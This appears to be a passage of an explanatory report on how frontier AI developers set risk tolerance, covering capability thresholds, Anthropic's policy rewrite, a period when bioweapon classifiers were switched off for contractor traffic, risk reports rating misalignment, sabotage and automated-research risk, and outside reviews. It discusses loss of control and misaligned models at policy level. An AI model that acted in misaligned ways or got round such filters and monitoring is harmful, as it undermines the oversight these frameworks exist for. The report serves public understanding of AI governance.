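| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and loss of control | Safeguards and a review of the safety case before release, and for some levels before large-scale internal use | Early-warning tests with alert levels below the critical level |
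| Meta (February 2025) | How far a model would help to carry out a catastrophic scenario | No release at "high" risk, and a halt to development at "critical" | Experts and senior managers judge the remaining risk |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Like Anthropic, it specifies how severe the harm would be but not how likely that harm must be before the company has to withhold a model. Meta's framework comes closest to a risk threshold because it starts from the harmful outcome and works back to what an attacker would need. But at the critical level, the test is whether the model would "uniquely" enable the attack, so a model may stay below that level if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

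Developers have sometimes acted as if a model had crossed a threshold when tests were inconclusive. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability in hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

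### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic made a similar decision when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier model had been under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting it from opportunistic theft. ASL-3 was meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. The policy required ASL-3 if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that threshold.

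Anthropic had concluded that ASL-2 was enough for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It said at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it applied the standard anyway. It added classifiers, separate models that check requests and replies and block a narrow class of dangerous information about weapons. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the large weight files and staff would have more chance to notice.

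These measures still left some risk. Anthropic designed them to stop extended help with making a weapon, not to block every commonly available fact. It expected people to find new ways around them and the filters to block some legitimate questions. It could remove the protections if it later concluded the model was below the threshold.

The decision shows that Anthropic had a limited appetite for risk when precautions were fairly cheap. The classifiers needed only moderate extra computation, and Anthropic later described the overall cost as reasonable. A company might decide differently if its safeguards doubled the cost of running a model or delayed its release by a year.

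The protection also had a large gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 until April 2026 the classifiers did not check any traffic on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logs that would have revealed the problem.

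Anthropic later used another model to search the exchanges, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. This conclusion depends heavily on the automated search, because staff read only 92 transcripts.

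The gap also affected Anthropic's estimate of its own risk. In February 2026, it rated the risk from its models as "very low" without considering the feedback platforms. In August, it raised the February rating to "low" and said it now thought other unknown problems of the same kind were more likely. The models' abilities had not changed, so a capability threshold alone would not have prompted this correction.

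### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026 because its evidence about dangerous abilities had become ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and it thought the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

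Anthropic's new policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and share information about threats with policymakers. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding, with every developer expected to make a strong argument that even a well-funded group would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't.

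Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and its own safeguards are weaker. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, although Anthropic remains free to pause.

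The company also replaced some fixed requirements with published goals, which it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months, it publishes risk reports on its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. These reports can reveal failures that a list of promised safeguards would not show, as the report on the feedback platforms did.

Critics see the rewrite as a broken promise. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the blog thezvi, that people relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. Anthropic replies that if one careful company paused, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

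The reply is a reasonable objection to an unconditional promise to pause. It is less convincing as a reason for the whole change, because Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears had not yet arisen. Anthropic could have kept the promise and made an exception for that situation. Instead, it now commits to delay only in exceptional cases, and somebody has to judge what competitors are doing before the commitment applies.

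### When the threshold moves

Anthropic has also changed the thresholds themselves. Until May 2026, its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the company's August report says that its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The models might therefore have crossed the old threshold.

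Anthropic says the new wording better matches the danger it is concerned about. This may be right, since saving an expert a week is different from replacing the expert. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the company corrected a badly worded limit or raised its risk appetite to match the risk it was already taking. *Anthropic Risk Report*, also on thezvi, argues for keeping to a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never adopt strict ones, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so.

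The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to define. Anthropic considers it crossed if either of two conditions is met. The first is that models could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost. The second is that progress has doubled in speed, AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if a model's effective computing power would normally grow 9-fold in a year, doubling the speed of progress would make it grow 81-fold, as much as it would normally grow in two years.

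In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is crossed only if the total speed of progress rises. For example, other sources of progress might slow so much that, without AI's help, effective computing power would grow only threefold a year instead of ninefold. If AI research tools brought growth back to ninefold, they would have doubled the speed of progress (two triplings a year instead of one), but the threshold would not be crossed because the total speed would be the same as before. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might well continue instead of accelerating. This makes the threshold a better warning of runaway progress but a worse measure of how much AI systems contribute to research.

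### How Anthropic states its overall risk

Anthropic describes overall risk in words in its reports. In early 2026 it put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible". Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks the risk from misalignment into eight claims. Misalignment here means a model acting in ways that a reasonable, fully informed person would find clearly objectionable. One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely". Another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low".

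Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents described earlier. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain and chose the higher rating, which acts as a safety margin. The company also had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the assessment. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

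Mowshowitz points out that the ratings have no strict definitions and that one of the eight claims puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low". If the overall rating includes that risk, it can't be lower than "low".

Numerical definitions would let readers check the rating. Suppose "very low" meant at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and "low" meant at most 1 in 1,000. In the earlier safety-case example, the 5% doubt raised the risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000, which would change the rating from "very low" to "low". Without definitions, two people can agree on a rating even if their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred.

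The outside evaluator METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable to the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

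The disagreement over the threshold matters because once a model crosses it, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report whose public version leaves out important information. METR reviewed this report anyway, with extensive access to private data. But in a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. The people who saw that evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

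The August report also discussed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it was "less confident" than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic used Model 2 heavily inside the company but had no plans to release it. The company therefore had a greater appetite for internal use than for public release, although a model could most easily influence its successors through internal use.

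### Grading the frameworks

Most developers say even less about how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

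The table gives the median for each part of the assessment. It also gives the score a company would get if, on every criterion, it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. Companies could improve their governance a lot by copying one another, but they would gain least in analysing and evaluating risk, which includes defining a tolerance, because no company had a good approach to copy.

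Stelling and colleagues want a company to state its risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm. The company would then pair each warning sign with a required safeguard and explain why that safeguard keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. A stated tolerance would also let outsiders notice when a company relaxes its standards.

The grades measure companies' written policies, so a company could score well and ignore its own policy, or score badly and be careful in practice. Scoring also involved judgement, and the criteria come from a framework that members of the same organisation, SaferAI, had helped to develop. Anthropic's 34% also predates its 2026 policy rewrite. Still, a low score for risk tolerance is hard to dismiss as subjective, because nobody can use a limit they can't measure to decide when to stop.

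Companies may also have a legal reason to stay vague. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A court could more easily judge whether a company had broken a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 than a promise to provide "appropriate" safeguards.

### Acceptance criteria and safety margins in the European Union

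The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show compliance with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer must set and justify criteria for deciding whether each serious large-scale risk is acceptable. The developer must define measurable tiers for each risk, based on a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

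The code also requires a safety margin, the distance kept between the estimated risk and the limit. The margin must allow for models that improve after testing, tests that fail to reveal a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. The EU therefore requires developers that sign the code to have a risk appetite and defend it, but lets them propose the level.

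Working out the margin is difficult even when a test gives a numerical score. One of Anthropic's tests measures how many of the company's past research problems a model can diagnose. The company thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2.

Suppose a developer wants to act while it is still at least two models away from 85%. If it expects each new model to gain 8 points, the difference between Mythos Preview and Model 2, it should act at 69%, and Model 2 is below that level. If it expects gains of 12.5 points, the difference between Mythos 5 and Model 2, it should act at 60%, which Model 2 has passed. Whether Model 2's score calls for action therefore depends on which earlier model the developer compares it with.

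Anthropic's first policy set a fixed margin, a sixfold buffer in effective computing power between the models it tested and the next threshold. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict how large a buffer it needed. That uncertainty supports a larger margin as well as a flexible one, since a developer that can't predict the next jump in ability has more reason to act early.

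### Comparing risk with competitors

A developer can also judge its model by marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. This is sensible for some decisions, since withholding a model that gives the same help as a free library book prevents very little harm. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

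The marginal risk of each model can be small even when the total risk is large. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year without AI, and 3% if attackers can use a certain kind of model. Two companies each have such a model. Once the first company releases its model, the second adds no risk by releasing its own, because attackers can already get the same help. The first company can then defend keeping its model available, because attackers could use the second company's model instead. Each company correctly reports a marginal risk of zero, although together they have raised the annual risk from 1% to 3%.

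The risk would fall only if both companies withdrew. Anthropic gives this problem as its reason for abandoning unconditional commitments. A regulator could require both to withdraw, but a company that considers only its own marginal risk has no reason to propose such a rule.

The baseline also shifts over time, as in the earlier example where each release was 10% riskier than the last. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that their standards could weaken together. A fixed baseline avoids this. For new biological weapons, Anthropic compares the expertise an attacker would need with what they would need if the best models were still those of 2023. The comparison will not become more lenient as newer models become widely available.

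Anthropic's policy adds two other safeguards. The company says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is limited. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. These rules make a shift in the baseline more visible but don't limit its size.

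### Putting numbers on the risk

Quantitative risk modelling is meant to supply the probabilities that capability thresholds leave out. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray et al., 2025), also from SaferAI, describes one approach. Analysts first describe a way harm could happen and divide it into quantities they can estimate. They estimate the risk without AI and choose indicators, such as scores on a hacking test. They then estimate how a given score would change each quantity, and combine the results into a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds a certain sum".

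Suppose the harm is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Without AI, criminals make 1,000 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs £200,000, so the annual damage is £10 million. Experts then estimate a range for each quantity, with 90% confidence, assuming criminals can use a new model.

| | Without AI | With the model, middle estimate | With the model, 90% range |
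|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 8.7% | 5% to 15% |
| Loss per success | £200,000 | £283,000 | £200,000 to £400,000 |
| Annual damage | £10 million | £35 million | £17 million to £72 million |

The range for damage assumes that the three quantities vary independently and that each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under these assumptions, damage has about an 11% chance of exceeding £60 million. But if the experts underestimated the model's general ability, all three estimates could be too low. In the extreme case where the quantities always rise and fall together, the 90% range widens to between £10 million and £120 million, and the chance of exceeding £60 million rises to about 23%.

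A developer whose stated tolerance was at most a 15% chance of damage above £60 million could go ahead under the first assumption but would need more safeguards under the second. It could also use these results to see what would help most. Halving the share of attacks that succeed would halve the damage, even if the model remained just as capable.

These estimates have little evidence behind them. The experts have to judge from a test score how much criminals' behaviour will change, and there are few past cases to show whether they do this well. The method is more promising for ransomware than for biological weapons, because analysts can compare ransomware predictions with thousands of real attacks each year. For rare catastrophes, its main use may be to show which assumption people disagree about, which a capability threshold doesn't show.

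### Decisions in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. These were the most visible decisions about risk appetite in late 2026, and they did not come from a company announcing that a model had crossed a threshold.

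The delay shows that the company will give up some time to reduce risk even when its written policy doesn't require it. It is less clear how much the delay reduces risk. Smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei opposes a general pause but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He doesn't say what probability of disaster would lead the company to that conclusion.

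Anthropic meanwhile took on many new investors when it launched the largest initial share sale on record on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A public statement released the day before criticised the risks the company was taking, and had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The Center for AI Safety led the statement and also publishes the newsletter in which Hiscott and Hendrycks write.

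Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Investors can use that warning to decide whether to buy shares, but it doesn't give people who own no shares a choice about whether to be exposed to the harm.

The US government has begun to ask for outside checks. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

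The companies accepted more scrutiny of how they manage risk when they agreed to the deadlines, but they did not accept a common limit on how much risk they may take. An auditor can check whether a company ran its tests, kept its logs switched on and followed its own policy. If the policy requires only that risk be "low", the auditor needs to know what the company means by "low" to judge whether it stayed within its limit.
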